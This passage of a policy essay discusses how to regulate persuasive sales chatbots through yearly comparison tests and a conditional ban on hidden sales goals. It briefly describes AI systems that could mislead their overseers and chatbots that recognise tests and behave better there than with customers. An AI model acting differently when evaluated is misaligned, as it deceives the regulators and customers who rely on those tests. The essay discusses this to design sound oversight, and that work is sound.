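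A clean record is weaker evidence of safety for systems that might mislead their overseers. Casper and colleagues note that nine successful launches helped make engineers complacent before the Challenger space shuttle broke up on its tenth. A modest chance of that kind of failure can justify research on detecting deception now, but it has no bearing on how to regulate a sales chatbot.

The trend best supports work that takes a long time or can't be done later. Researchers can still recruit salespeople who learned their trade before chatbots for comparison, but in ten years few may be left. Laws such as the EU's proposed Digital Fairness Act also take years to go into effect, so a legislature that waits for proof will act too late if use grows much faster than that.

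That delay doesn't justify banning today's systems for what later ones might do, because a ban would immediately block useful persuasion. A legislature could instead write a conditional restriction now. For example, a regulator would repeat the headphones experiment every year, and a ban on hidden sales goals would take effect if the chatbot's lead over the human seller stayed above ten points for two years running. People would have to agree on the ten-point threshold before knowing which side the results would favour. The regulator would also have to obtain its chatbots the way an ordinary shop does, because a chatbot that recognised the experiment could behave better there than it does with customers. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* notes that frontier models increasingly distinguish tests from real use.
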